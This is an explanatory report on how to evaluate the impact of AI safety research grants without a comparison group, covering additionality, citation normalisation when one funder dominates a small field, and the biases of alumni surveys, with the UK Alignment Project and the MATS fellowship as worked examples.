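# Evaluating the impact of AI safety research funding when there is no counterfactual or comparable peer group

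## Why AI safety funding is hard to compare with anything

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for much of it through grants. Impact evaluation is the branch of policy research concerned with what changed because of a programme. Evaluators usually compare people or organisations that received support with similar ones that did not, but such comparisons are seldom possible in AI safety.

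In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, announced the first 60 grants of the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on building AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. One went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they work on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal settings during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but which of many possible solutions they will reach is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, designed to follow a known probability distribution. The grant pays to test it at meaningful scale. If it works, developers may be able to steer training towards safer models.

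Suppose the test succeeds and by 2030 an AI company trains its models this way. An official at the institute then has to say what the grant achieved.

### The terms of the question

The company's use of the method would let the official make an *impact claim*, a statement that funded work changed something outside the project, such as a standard, a product, a policy or a career. The claim rests on a *theory of change*, the written steps by which a funder expects money to lead to its intended result. Here the steps might be the grant, the test, more predictable training, adoption by developers and finally safer AI systems. The institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change before the final decision, so the official should have one on file.

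Even if every step took place, the grant may not be the reason, because the method existed before the money did. The official needs to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the funding. Nobody can observe this, so evaluators have to estimate it. *Additionality* is the part of the outcome that would not have occurred without the funding. *What Methods Work for Evaluating the Impact of Public Investments in RD&I* (Rosemberg, Obando and El-Rayyes, 2024), a report for the UK science ministry on research, development and innovation, calls what might have happened anyway "deadweight".

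Additionality has two parts. The official must ask whether this team would have done this work anyway, with other money or in spare hours. She must also ask whether, if the team had not, someone equally good would have done it instead. A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let V be the value of the result, p the chance that the same team would have produced it without the grant, and q the chance that, failing them, somebody else would have produced an equally good one in time to be useful. The expected additional value is then

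(1 − p) × (1 − q) × V.

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance (p) that the researchers would have found other funding, and a 0.4 chance (q) that someone else would have produced the same result if they had not. With these invented numbers, the grant can be credited with 30% of the value of a fully successful project. Estimating p and q requires different evidence. The researchers know something about p because they know what other funding they had in view, but they may know very little about q because it depends on the plans of people they have never met. Timing affects both. If the same result would have arrived two years later, the grant brought it forward by two years, which could be worth a great deal if AI companies settle on their training methods in that interval and almost nothing if they do not.

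The second part of the question concerns *displacement*, which occurs when a gain for the funded person or project only replaces an equally good one elsewhere. It commonly happens through hiring. If a grant pays for a doctoral student who would otherwise have joined an equally useful project, it moves the student without adding any research.

Evaluators who claim *attribution* state how much of an outcome a grant caused, for example that it brought the company's adoption of the optimiser forward by eighteen months. Those who claim *contribution* state that the grant was one of the causes and how it worked, for example that it paid for the test that persuaded the company's engineers. An evaluator may have good evidence for contribution but none for attribution.

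### How an ordinary evaluation builds a baseline

Evaluators use a *baseline*, a measured stand-in for what would have happened without the programme. To evaluate a fund that gives grants to small firms, for example, an evaluator picks an outcome that firms already record, such as sales, and finds firms that resemble the winners but received nothing. She measures both groups before the grants and again some years later. If the winners' sales rose by 30% and the others' by 20%, she credits the programme with the difference of ten percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, is sound only if the two groups' sales would have moved in parallel without the grants. Evaluators can't test this directly, so they check whether sales moved in parallel before the grants, which would suggest the assumption holds.

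Evaluators most fear a *selection effect*, a difference between funded and unfunded people that existed before the funding and that the evaluator mistakes for its result. A panel that picks the strongest applicants creates one on purpose. A lottery removes it. Innovate UK, the UK government's innovation agency, held one between 2012 and 2016 for vouchers worth up to £5,000, which small firms could spend on outside expertise. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) describes a study of the lottery by Kleine and colleagues, who compared 1,107 firms that won a voucher with 356 that lost. Winners were more likely to obtain outside funding for innovation and to set up new internal processes to manage it, but the researchers found no evidence of an effect on patents or trademark applications, perhaps because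 they followed the firms for only two years.

Evaluators often rank such designs on the five-level Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues introduced in 1998. The scale orders designs by how well they identify a cause. The version below follows Frontier Economics.

| Level | What the evaluator compares | What the design requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funded and unfunded groups at one moment, or a funded group before and after | Outcome data alone; the evaluator cannot credit any difference to the programme |
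| 2 | The same, with an adjustment for other influences | Data on those influences |
| 3 | The change in a funded group and the change in a similar unfunded group | An unfunded group that would have moved in parallel |
| 4 | Groups that something close to chance has divided, such as a cut-off score (regression discontinuity) | A rule that the funder really followed, and enough cases near the line |
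| 5 | Groups that a lottery has divided | Random allocation, which the funder must build into the programme |

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, commissioned the Frontier Economics review to learn which of these designs research funders use. The consultants found 147 papers and chose 30 to read in full: 16 evaluations of research and innovation programmes, six evaluations from other fields such as health, and eight theoretical papers. Difference-in-differences was the most common method, and the only one that had been applied to every broad type of UKRI programme. The voucher lottery was the only randomised trial of a research or innovation programme in the set, although the consultants had looked for more. They found more evaluations of innovation outcomes, such as a firm's patents and products, than of research outcomes. They caution that their findings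 describe those 30 studies and not the whole literature. All but one of the 30 were published works, all in English.

Rosemberg and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger collection of 107 evaluations commissioned by public funders. None was a randomised trial, and of the 31 that used a quasi-experimental comparison group, 74% studied companies. They explain that official statistics already contain firms' exports, investment and employment, and that programmes that have supported more than 100 companies are easier to find than programmes that have supported more than 100 researchers. Funders also accept rankings of businesses more readily than rankings of academics. For scale, they note that the Research Excellence Framework, which assesses the quality of British university research, cost £471m to run.

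Rosemberg and colleagues also doubt that the Maryland scale suits research funding at all. The scale ranks studies by their control groups, so an evaluation without one ranks at the bottom however careful it is, although on the Frontier Economics version a before-and-after study that adjusts for other influences can reach level 2. They argue that in small specialist fields a control group may not exist, because public programmes have supported virtually every important player in some way. Their examples are the emerging quantum industry and the building of spacecraft and launchers, both of which AI safety resembles.

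### Why the baseline is missing

AI safety funders ultimately want to prevent harm, but an averted disaster leaves no record the way extra sales show up in a firm's accounts. If no AI catastrophe occurs, safety research may have prevented it, or the danger may have been smaller than the funders feared. If one does occur, the research may still have reduced the odds. Evaluators can observe only one history, which fits several explanations. Projects that act as a kind of insurance are even harder to judge. When OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, it argued for research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale", as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported. If the dominant methods do scale, such a project will look like a waste to an evaluator who sees only what happened, though funding it may have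 been sensible. So evaluators fall back on intermediate steps in the theory of change that they can measure, such as a published result or a company's adoption of a technique, and have to assume that these steps lead to safety.

Results also take years. Rosemberg and colleagues put the delay between research support and its effects at up to a decade or more. Their example is particle accelerators, which physicists at CERN built for research and others later adapted for cancer treatment. One can trace that development back 20 years through many public and private investments, and the longer the history, the harder it is to tell which investment mattered. Funders cannot wait that long before deciding on further grants. The UK government announced the first Alignment Project grants in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which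 also promised a second round for the summer of 2026, when the first projects would have been a few months old. That round seems not to have happened. By August the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The first projects were almost certainly too new for their results to have prompted the change.

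The simplest comparison, between a grantee's record before and after the award, is unreliable when a field is growing quickly. If a team published two alignment papers in the three years before its grant and six in the three years after, its output tripled, but the output of teams without a grant may have tripled too. Funding for the Alignment Project grew from just over £15m at its launch in July 2025 to £27m in February 2026. Difference-in-differences can subtract a common trend only if both groups share it, and panels tend to choose people who are already improving. Frontier Economics cites an evaluation of a regional innovation programme in East Germany in which the supported firms' research spending, staff numbers and turnover were already on a different path before the support began. UK AISI also invited applications from researchers who had never considered alignment before, and a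 mathematician who has just entered the field has no earlier record in it from which to draw a trend. UK AISI warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on later ones, so an outcome that seemed right to measure at the time of the award may be irrelevant when the project ends.

The funders are few, and they act together. The Alignment Project's website lists sixteen backers, including government institutes from Britain, Canada and Australia, the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Funders also form smaller alliances. For example, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures are offering about $10m, through a call for proposals titled *Middle Powers and Transformative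 AI*, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

Pooling makes it hard to tell what any one funder's money paid for. OpenAI gave £5.6m and, according to Business Today, said that the money had no influence on selection and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. If so, OpenAI is responsible only for the projects that would otherwise have fallen just below the cutoff. If the whole £27m went to the 60 projects, as now reported on the fund's website, the average grant was £450,000 and OpenAI's money covered about a dozen. (In February the government described the £27m as "available", so the true average may be lower.) An outsider cannot tell which dozen, and there may be no single cutoff, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the first round before OpenAI joined, allowed each funder in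 the coalition to score applications by its own criteria.

Joint funding also makes rejected applicants a poor comparison group. Forty-one shortlisted teams got no grant, but each was to spend four weeks before the decision improving its proposal with an expert the institute had assigned, so these teams had already received part of what the fund offers. The coalition's members have also seen the teams' ideas and are free to fund them separately. Bloch and colleagues, whose study appears in the Frontier Economics review, faced this problem when they compared researchers who won grants from the Danish Council for Independent Research between 2001 and 2008 with rejected applicants. Winners were seven percentage points more likely to become professors, but the effect on publications and citations was slight. The evaluators could not verify whether rejected applicants had found other support.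 If many had, the comparison would understate the effect of a grant. Three-quarters of the winners who answered a survey said that the grant had led to further applications or grants, which suggests that one funder's decision influences the next funder's and that both deserve part of the credit for a later success.

Sometimes a program funds so many recipients that too few are left for a comparison group. When the European Commission evaluated the EU's regional development spending on research from 2007 to 2013, the evaluators could not use matching or difference-in-differences because too few regions had gone without the money. They instead used contribution analysis, which tests an account of how the funding led to results without relying on a comparison group.

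One could try to build a comparison for the whole field with the synthetic control method, which combines several untreated cases into a weighted average that tracks the treated case before the programme began. Autant-Bernard and colleagues applied it to four large French companies that had joined publicly supported research institutes, using 22 other companies for comparison. They obtained a usable match for three of the four. The programme raised research spending at one, made no difference at another and lowered it at the third. AI safety has no comparable pool of untreated cases. Other branches of machine learning have also grown fast, but safety recruits from them, so funding safety changes the fields that would serve as its control. Research on preventing pandemics also aims to avert rare disasters, but it does not follow the pace of AI. A weighted average of the two might happen to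 track the past growth of AI safety, but there would be little reason to trust it for the following year.

### What a funder could still arrange

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and could have created part of the missing baseline by choosing at random among the proposals its reviewers judged good enough. That would have put it at the top of the Maryland scale. However, Frontier Economics recommends lotteries for small, mainly financial support that every recipient gets in the same form. The Alignment Project fits that description poorly because its grants range from £50,000 to £1m, and its application guidance promises each grantee a customised package of cash, computing credits and expert help. Research programmes also tend to produce a few great successes among many failures, and 60 projects are too few to yield a reliable average when one or two of them may account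 for nearly all the value. A lottery might provide useful evidence on whether a grant changes what researchers publish or where they work three years later, but little evidence on whether AI became safer.

Funders can also ask about additionality before they pay. UK AISI does this in another of its programmes, the Challenge Fund, whose *Grants* page calls for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have every reason to say their work qualifies, and their answer covers only their own plans, not whether other teams might have done the work. The Alignment Project judged first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, none of which covers additionality. The team criterion rewards expertise and a track record, so it favours the people most likely to have found money elsewhere.

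The guidance describes one step for evaluating a grant afterwards. The grantee submits a final report on findings, deliverables and outcomes, and the Alignment Project's own team checks whether the grantee has done what the two sides agreed. This will show whether Silverstein and Ganguli ran their test. To find out what difference it made, the official in 2030 will start with these reports and a list of publications.

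## Counting papers, citations and downloads

By 2030 the official at UK AISI will have final reports from the first 60 grants of the Alignment Project. She can count the papers the teams list, look up each paper's citation count, and ask how many times people have downloaded the code. Evaluators call these *outputs*, the direct products of research. In *Assessment, evaluations, and definitions of research impact*, Penfield, Baker and colleagues (2014) distinguish outputs from outcomes, such as new products, and from impact, the value that research adds.

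Funders start with outputs because the figures cost little to collect and are available early. British evaluators can draw on Researchfish and Gateway to Research, which UKRI already uses. Rosemberg and colleagues suggest that funders also record each researcher's ORCID, a unique identifier, so that it takes less work to link grants to other data. Nobody can observe knowledge passing from one researcher to another, but citations leave a record, and Rosemberg and colleagues list citation analysis among the remedies for this difficulty. Because the final effects may be a decade away, evaluators also look for *lead indicators*, early signals of later impact, and early citations are an obvious candidate.

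### Dividing by the field average

A raw citation count is hard to interpret because it depends on a paper's age, type and field. *Methods for the generation of normalized citation impact scores in bibliometrics* (2014) gives an average of 7.34 citations for articles from 2010 and 22.53 for those from 2000, so 20 citations is above average for a 2010 article but below average for one from 2000. Review articles attract many more citations than ordinary ones, and life scientists cite far more than information scientists do.

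*Field normalisation* corrects for these differences by division. As Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, define it, a paper's normalised score is its actual citations divided by its expected citations, meaning the average for all papers of the same field and year, and often the same type. To score a funder, the evaluator averages over the funder's papers. If paper *i* has cᵢ citations and an expected number eᵢ, the score for *n* papers is

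(1/n) × (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ).

A score of 1 is the average of the whole database, and 2 is twice that average. Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, used to divide total citations by total expected citations. *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010) gives both this formula and the newer one. Suppose a funder has one older paper with 30 citations where 20 is usual, and one recent paper with 6 where 2 is usual. The old formula gives 36/22, or 1.64. The new one averages the two papers' ratios, 1.5 and 3, and gives 2.25, because the recent paper counts as much as the older one. That suits a funder whose grants are new, although a ratio based on an expected count of only 2 is unreliable.

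### When the funder is much of the field

A field-normalized citation score divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, including the funded papers. Including them hardly matters in a large field, but it can hide much of the difference between funded and unfunded papers when one funder supports much of a small field. In a hypothetical field of 100 papers, all of the same year and type, one funder supported 60 papers, which average 12 citations, and the other 40 average 8. The field average is (60 × 12 + 40 × 8)/100 = 10.4, so the funded papers score 12/10.4, or 1.15. An official would read this as 15% above average, although the funded papers averaged 1.5 times as many citations as the unfunded ones.

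In general, if the funder supports a share *s* of the field, and its papers earn *r* times the citations of the rest, the score is

r / (1 + s(r − 1)).

Here is what happens to the same advantage, r = 1.5, as the funder's share of the field grows.

| Share of the field's papers that the funder supports | Score when funded papers earn 1.5 times the citations | Highest score possible |
|---|---|---|
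| 10% | 1.43 | 10 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 3.33 |
| 60% | 1.15 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.11 |

The last column is 1/s, the score the funder would get if nobody ever cited an unfunded paper. A funder that supports the whole field scores exactly 1, however good or bad its papers are. If a funder expands over ten years and keeps the same advantage over everyone else, its score could still fall.

An evaluator who spots the problem can take the funded papers out of the denominator and report 12/8 = 1.5. This corrects the ratio if enough unfunded papers remain to give a stable average. Other indicators avoid the average citation count. *Citation score normalized by cited references (CSNCR)* (2016) proposes dividing citations by the average number of references in the field's papers, as a sign of how freely its researchers cite. If that average were 40 in the invented field, the funded papers would score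 0.3 and the others 0.2. The ratio is still 1.5, but 0.3 means little without a score for the unfunded papers, so the evaluator still needs a comparison group.

A few very highly cited papers can also distort the average. The Leiden Ranking, a league table of universities, gave the University of Göttingen a normalised score of 2.04 in its 2011/2012 edition, the second highest of 500 universities. That score included a 2008 paper that had been cited more than 16,000 times by the end of 2010. Without that paper, Göttingen would have scored 1.09 and ranked 219th, according to *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012).

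Grant programmes are far smaller than universities, so one highly cited paper can change their scores more. If one of the 60 funded papers in the invented field gained another 300 citations, the funder's score would rise from 1.15 to 1.27. If one of the 40 unfunded papers gained them instead, the score would drop to 0.90, although the funded work had not changed. Real AI safety citations are very uneven. According to *AI safety*, a statistics page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 had American authors and averaged 48 citations. The 1,643 of them that appear to belong to the field's most-cited tenth averaged 235. By those figures, about 14% of the articles received about two-thirds of the citations.

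*Remaining problems with the "New Crown Indicator" (MNCS) of the CWTS* (2010) proposed using the median instead of the average. The Leiden Ranking's preferred measure is the share of a university's papers that are among the most-cited 10% of their field and year, on which Göttingen came 238th. A single famous paper barely changes this share, but a landmark result counts the same as a merely good one, and funders of research often hope for a few landmarks. The measure also has the same problem with dominant funders. If all ten of the top papers in the invented field were funded, they would make up 10 of the funder's 60 papers, or 17%, which is again the normal 10% multiplied by 1/s.

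### Where the field ends

To use any of these scores, the evaluator must decide which papers make up the field. Waltman and van Eck argue that no objective answer exists. Within information science, for example, papers on citation statistics attract more citations than papers on libraries. An evaluator could treat that difference as noise and correct for it, then do the same for topics within citation statistics, and so on until no differences were left to measure. Waltman and van Eck call the choice of how narrowly to define the field "a normative decision".

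The choice of comparison field can determine a safety funder's citation score. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the average AI safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16. A funder of average safety papers would therefore score about 1.75 against AI as a whole (the averages don't account for the articles' ages, so the true figure may differ). That score would measure the popularity of the topic. If the evaluator defines the field more narrowly to avoid this, each funder's papers make up a larger share of it, which pulls the score back towards 1.

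Researchers have tried for years to separate AI safety papers from other work in publication databases. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, wrote a search for each of eleven topics, from value alignment to privacy, and adjusted the searches in Scopus, a commercial database, until about 90% of the results were relevant. This limits the number of irrelevant papers but doesn't measure how many relevant ones the searches missed. They dropped the topic of verifiability because every search for it returned too many irrelevant papers. They found strong growth since 2015, driven mostly by work on explaining what AI systems do. Their results also included 1,017 papers with the keyword "decision trees" and 929 with "fuzzy systems", so they probably included a good deal of ordinary applied machine learning.

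Later efforts have used trained classifiers or language models to read titles and abstracts. ETO deliberately uses a broad definition and warns that its model sometimes includes papers that don't belong. Two counts from 2026 use a much narrower definition, centred on highly capable systems that might escape control or help people do serious harm. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers the three largest machine learning conferences. The most recent, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), examined ten conferences to see how far safety research addresses harm to Black communities, and found hardly any that does.

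| Count | What it covers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% of AI research |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

Both narrow counts show the same steep rise. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The forum post puts the share at 6.1% for 2025 and 8.3% for the first two conferences of 2026. The agreement is weaker evidence than if their methods had differed more, because both teams sorted papers into nearly the same four classes and used DeepSeek language models.

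Other evidence suggests that the boundary between safety and other AI research is unclear. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, only 27.3% met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition, and most of the rest were classified as general machine learning or reliability. Silva and Oduro's own total depends on how central safety must be to a paper. Their first pass kept 3,172 papers, and a second, which dropped those that mention safety only in passing, left 2,182. When they repeated the second pass on a sample with a different language model, the two models agreed 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

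These differences affect the formula for dominant funders. The forum post's compilers searched acknowledgements and found that 120 of their 2,328 papers, about 5%, credit Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. The next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, had 10. But only about 600 of the papers had any link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list, and if one takes those as the field, Open Philanthropy's share is about 20%. A funder with an advantage of 1.5 would score 1.46 in the wider field and 1.36 in the narrower one. The distortion is therefore modest across the big conferences, but it could be severe in a specialty. The compilers found only nine papers in eight years on AI control, which is about keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to, and a single funder could easily have paid for most of them. Nine papers are also too few for a usable average.

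### Work the databases do not hold

Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much of the interesting work in AI safety never reached a peer-reviewed outlet and appeared instead as preprints, blog posts or even comments under blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, had decided not to publish most of its research for security reasons. The forum post's count excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, though its compilers say these still make up a large part of the field.

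The gap is probably larger for some topics than others. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3% of their total, on control, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. They concluded that safety researchers rarely study the catastrophes they warn about. That may be true of conference papers, but their count leaves out preprints and industry reports, where a company or government institute would be likely to publish tests of its own models. An evaluator relying on their count could wrongly conclude that a grant for such tests had produced nothing.

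Code is easier to count than it used to be, because sites that host software and datasets display downloads. The Assuring Autonomy programme, a British effort to make autonomous systems safe, reported its downloads along with its citations. A download count measures file transfers, so a laboratory whose servers reinstall a package every night may add hundreds, while a company that fetches it once and builds it into every product adds one. Evaluators also have nothing like a field average for downloads, so they can't easily tell whether 5,000 is a lot for a safety tool two years after release.

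The most valuable use of research may leave no public record. If an AI company adopted the training method that Silverstein and Ganguli are testing, its engineers would have no reason to cite the work, and the company might want to keep that from competitors.

### What counts can support

A list of papers shows that the team did the work, and citations show that others noticed it. With a sensible comparison, citations can also show that the work got more attention than most. This evidence is useful, especially to a funder deciding whether a project has stalled. But Penfield and colleagues note that traditional bibliometrics give only a partial picture of impact, "with no link to causality". High counts may reflect a selection effect, where the funder chose researchers whose work would have been widely cited anyway.

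Joint funding makes the problem worse. Each of the Alignment Project's sixteen backers could truthfully list every paper from a shared grant, and their combined total would be sixteen times the actual output. The Leiden Ranking handles a similar problem among universities by fractional counting. If two of the five addresses on a paper belong to one university, that university gets credit for 0.4 of the paper. Funders could also divide papers, for instance in proportion to the money each gave. This would stop the double counting but would not measure additionality.

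Citations between grantees can also inflate the counts. Researchers with the same funder go to the same workshops and read each other's drafts. If each of the 60 funded papers in the invented field cited four of the others, those citations would account for the whole gap between 12 and 8. The Leiden Ranking excludes citations by a paper's own authors. It would make sense for a safety funder to exclude citations from its other grantees too, at least as a check.

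Citations are an even less direct measure of whether AI became safer. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better is useful to anyone selling a chatbot, so people with no interest in safety can end up citing it. Someone may also cite a paper to refute it. The forum post's compilers considered scoring papers on their relevance to existential risk, but they found that language models judged this poorly and that even human judgements could contradict each other.

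The best-known statement of such cautions is the Leiden Manifesto, ten principles that the science-policy scholar Diana Hicks and colleagues published in 2015. It recommends that evaluators use numbers to support expert judgement, measure performance against the institution's mission, allow for differences between fields and avoid false precision. It also warns that indicators change behaviour. If a safety funder renewed grants based on citations, a young researcher would have an incentive to choose interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, which has 657 conference papers, over control, which has nine.

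Defenders of citation measures reply that normalised citation rates generally agree well with the judgement of peers. *Partition-based Field Normalization* (2013) reports this claim but warns that small research communities need their own reference set. Citation measures are also cheaper than paying experts to read research, as Britain does for its universities. Defenders can also argue that the choice of indicator matters little on a large scale, since the average score and the top-10% share correlated at 0.98 across the 500 universities in the Leiden Ranking. But even the smallest of those universities had published about 3,200 papers in five years, and Göttingen's average was still badly wrong. The Alignment Project's 60 grants would each have to produce more than 50 papers to reach that size together.

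## Asking the people who were funded

In 2030, Silverstein and Ganguli will know things that no citation database contains, such as which other funders they approached and what they put aside to do the funded work. The obvious way to learn whether they would have done that work without the grant is to ask them. Evaluators call the answers *self-reports*.

Research funders mostly collect grantees' accounts through final reports, like the one the Alignment Project requires. Grantees write the report when the funding ends, and nearly all comply because the funder can refuse their next application. But the report comes too early to describe effects that take years, and the person who signs it may want another grant. Training programmes rely more on alumni surveys, which are optional questionnaires about jobs and publications sent months or years after participants leave. Either can include the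 question, "Would this have happened without us?"

MSRI (2019), a mathematics institute in California, surveyed its former postdoctoral fellows with the help of an independent consultant. It had run a similar study of earlier fellows and could borrow from other institutions' questionnaires, but it still called the counterfactual the most difficult issue in evaluating impact.

### Who answers

MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, has published more about its alumni than most. In early to mid-2024, it surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46%, responded.

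MATS found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, and that the same share thought a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The first figure describes only what respondents were working on, not why.

Non-response alone leaves the share of alumni working on alignment very uncertain. Of the 72 respondents, 56 said they work on alignment, but another 85 alumni did not answer. If none of those 85 works on alignment, the true share is 56 out of 157, or 36%. If they all do, it is 141 out of 157, or 90%. The gap between those limits, 54 percentage points, equals the share of alumni who did not answer. This holds for any yes-or-no question, so a larger survey with the same response rate would have an equally wide range.

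Both extremes are unlikely, but it is hard to say where the truth lies between them. Someone who has left the field has little reason to open the email. A correction MATS made to its report gives a small hint. One of the 72 respondents said they were working on AI capabilities, that is, making systems more powerful. Two other alumni said the same, but they first answered in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. MATS warned against simply adding those two, because other alumni had also answered late. Even so, survey researchers often look at late answers because people who need several reminders may resemble those who never reply.

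A funder can narrow the range with little work by looking up some of the people who did not answer. Suppose MATS had picked 20 of the 85 at random, searched for them online and found 12 working on alignment. The estimated overall share would then be about 68%, and probably between 57% and 80% given the small sample. In fact, MATS set out to look up every alumnus, since people's employers are usually public.

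MATS's next survey has a bigger problem because MATS gives no response rate, so nobody can work out how far non-response could have skewed the results. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni of cohorts 1.0 to 8.1 responded, and MATS analysed the 106 whose latest cohort was 4.0 or later. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to take part, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

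Cohort 5.1 shows how much it could matter who replies to a survey. This was an extension phase in 2024 that let 36 scholars continue their research. That December, MATS found that 61% of them were working full-time on AI safety, many independently or as doctoral students. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. All four people from the cohort who answered the 2025 survey worked at an AI safety organisation and had published. Some of the 36 will have found jobs in the months between, and some may appear under a later cohort, but four people who chose to reply can't represent the rest.

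The 2025 employment figures are doubtful for another reason. Across all the cohorts in the table, about 95% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a "frontier lab", one of the companies building the most advanced models, so most respondents would have to be in both groups. Someone on a lab's safety team might be, but MATS's written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to 80% or more. MATS also counted blank answers as "no", which lowers some figures. For example, it recorded alumni who skipped the question about funding as having received none.

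Evaluators can avoid non-response by looking up what people did instead of asking them. For *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, staff at BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, looked up each of the 342 people they had admitted to find signs of work on AI safety. They could compare the results with the application forms, from which they judged that only 18 people (5%) had been working on AI safety at the start. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a dataset of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, reports that 80% now work in AI safety. MATS also tracks its fellows' papers and citations, and its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker with 584 entries for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0.

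Searching public profiles gives far better coverage than a survey, but it introduces its own errors. A researcher with no public profile looks like someone who left the field, and staff who hope to find safety work may be generous about what counts. Public profiles also can't show why someone changed career. Chris Clay, who compiled the fellowship dataset, asked others to work out how many of these people would have entered the field anyway.

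### What they remember and what they still want

To answer the 2024 questionnaire's question about the programme's influence, alumni of the first MATS programme had to recall what they had been planning more than two years earlier, in late 2021, before they had colleagues in the field. People tend to rebuild such memories from what happened next. An alumnus who is now an alignment researcher may feel that he was always going to become one, and so understate the programme's influence. Another may overstate it by remembering a dramatic turning point. Without a record from the time, an evaluator can't tell which error is more common.

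Asking the same question at the start and at the end reduces reliance on memory. Before and after its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars about obstacles to a successful alignment career. Most obstacles had shrunk, above all the lack of mentorship and collaborators. Funding had become a bigger obstacle, and over 60% still saw their publication record as one at the end. The result for funding makes the others more believable, because scholars who were only being polite would have marked everything as improved. The improvements may not be due to MATS, though, since a scholar who had spent those months in a university laboratory might also have found a mentor.

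Respondents may answer favourably out of politeness or self-interest. One alumnus called MATS among the most significant events of their life, and someone who felt that way would probably not answer coldly. Many respondents also still needed help. In the 2024 survey, 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations and 46% from more connections to research collaborators. In 2025, 21 respondents listed a mentor's reference among the ways the programme had helped them. People who depend on a small network can favour it without lying, by choosing the more generous of two honest answers. The pressure to do so is stronger in a final report, which carries the grantee's name and goes straight to the person who decides on renewals.

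MATS asked its alumni outright whether the programme had made any outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. Many said no, but one thought that staying in a job as a machine learning engineer would have taught them harder technical skills. Another said that leaving for a while had slightly damaged their relationship with their doctoral supervisor, and a third had come away feeling out of place in the field. Evaluators learn more from these critical answers than from testimonials because the respondents had nothing to gain by giving them, but the answers come only from people who still cared enough to reply.

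### Imagining another past

Even an honest respondent with a perfect memory has to guess what would have happened without the funding, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. A researcher who thinks there was an 80% chance of writing the same paper anyway can honestly answer that it "possibly would not have happened", while "probably would not have happened" means that chance was less than half. MATS's headline figure of 78% combines the two answers.

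About 49 of the 72 respondents had published alignment research. If the question applied only to them, 38 chose one of the two answers. The table below shows two hypothetical splits of those 38. The last row assumes that each person had one publication, that "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and that "probably" means a 75% chance.

| | Most said "possibly" | Most said "probably" |
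|---|---|---|
| Chose "probably" | 8 | 30 |
| Chose "possibly" | 30 | 8 |
| Headline with both answers pooled | 78% | 78% |
| Headline with "probably" alone | 16% | 61% |
| Publications that depended on MATS, on average | 13.5 (28%) | 24.5 (50%) |

The headline figure is the same in both cases, although the programme deserves nearly twice as much credit in one as in the other. In both, it deserves far less than 78%. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, and 45% of respondents had published one, so many of the works may also have been short.

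Some answers suggest that respondents had no clear alternative in mind. One alumnus had organised two conferences on alignment and singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics. This person said that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened in any form without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. Perhaps the answers were about different conferences. If not, they can't all be true, because a programme can't speed up something that would never have happened without it.

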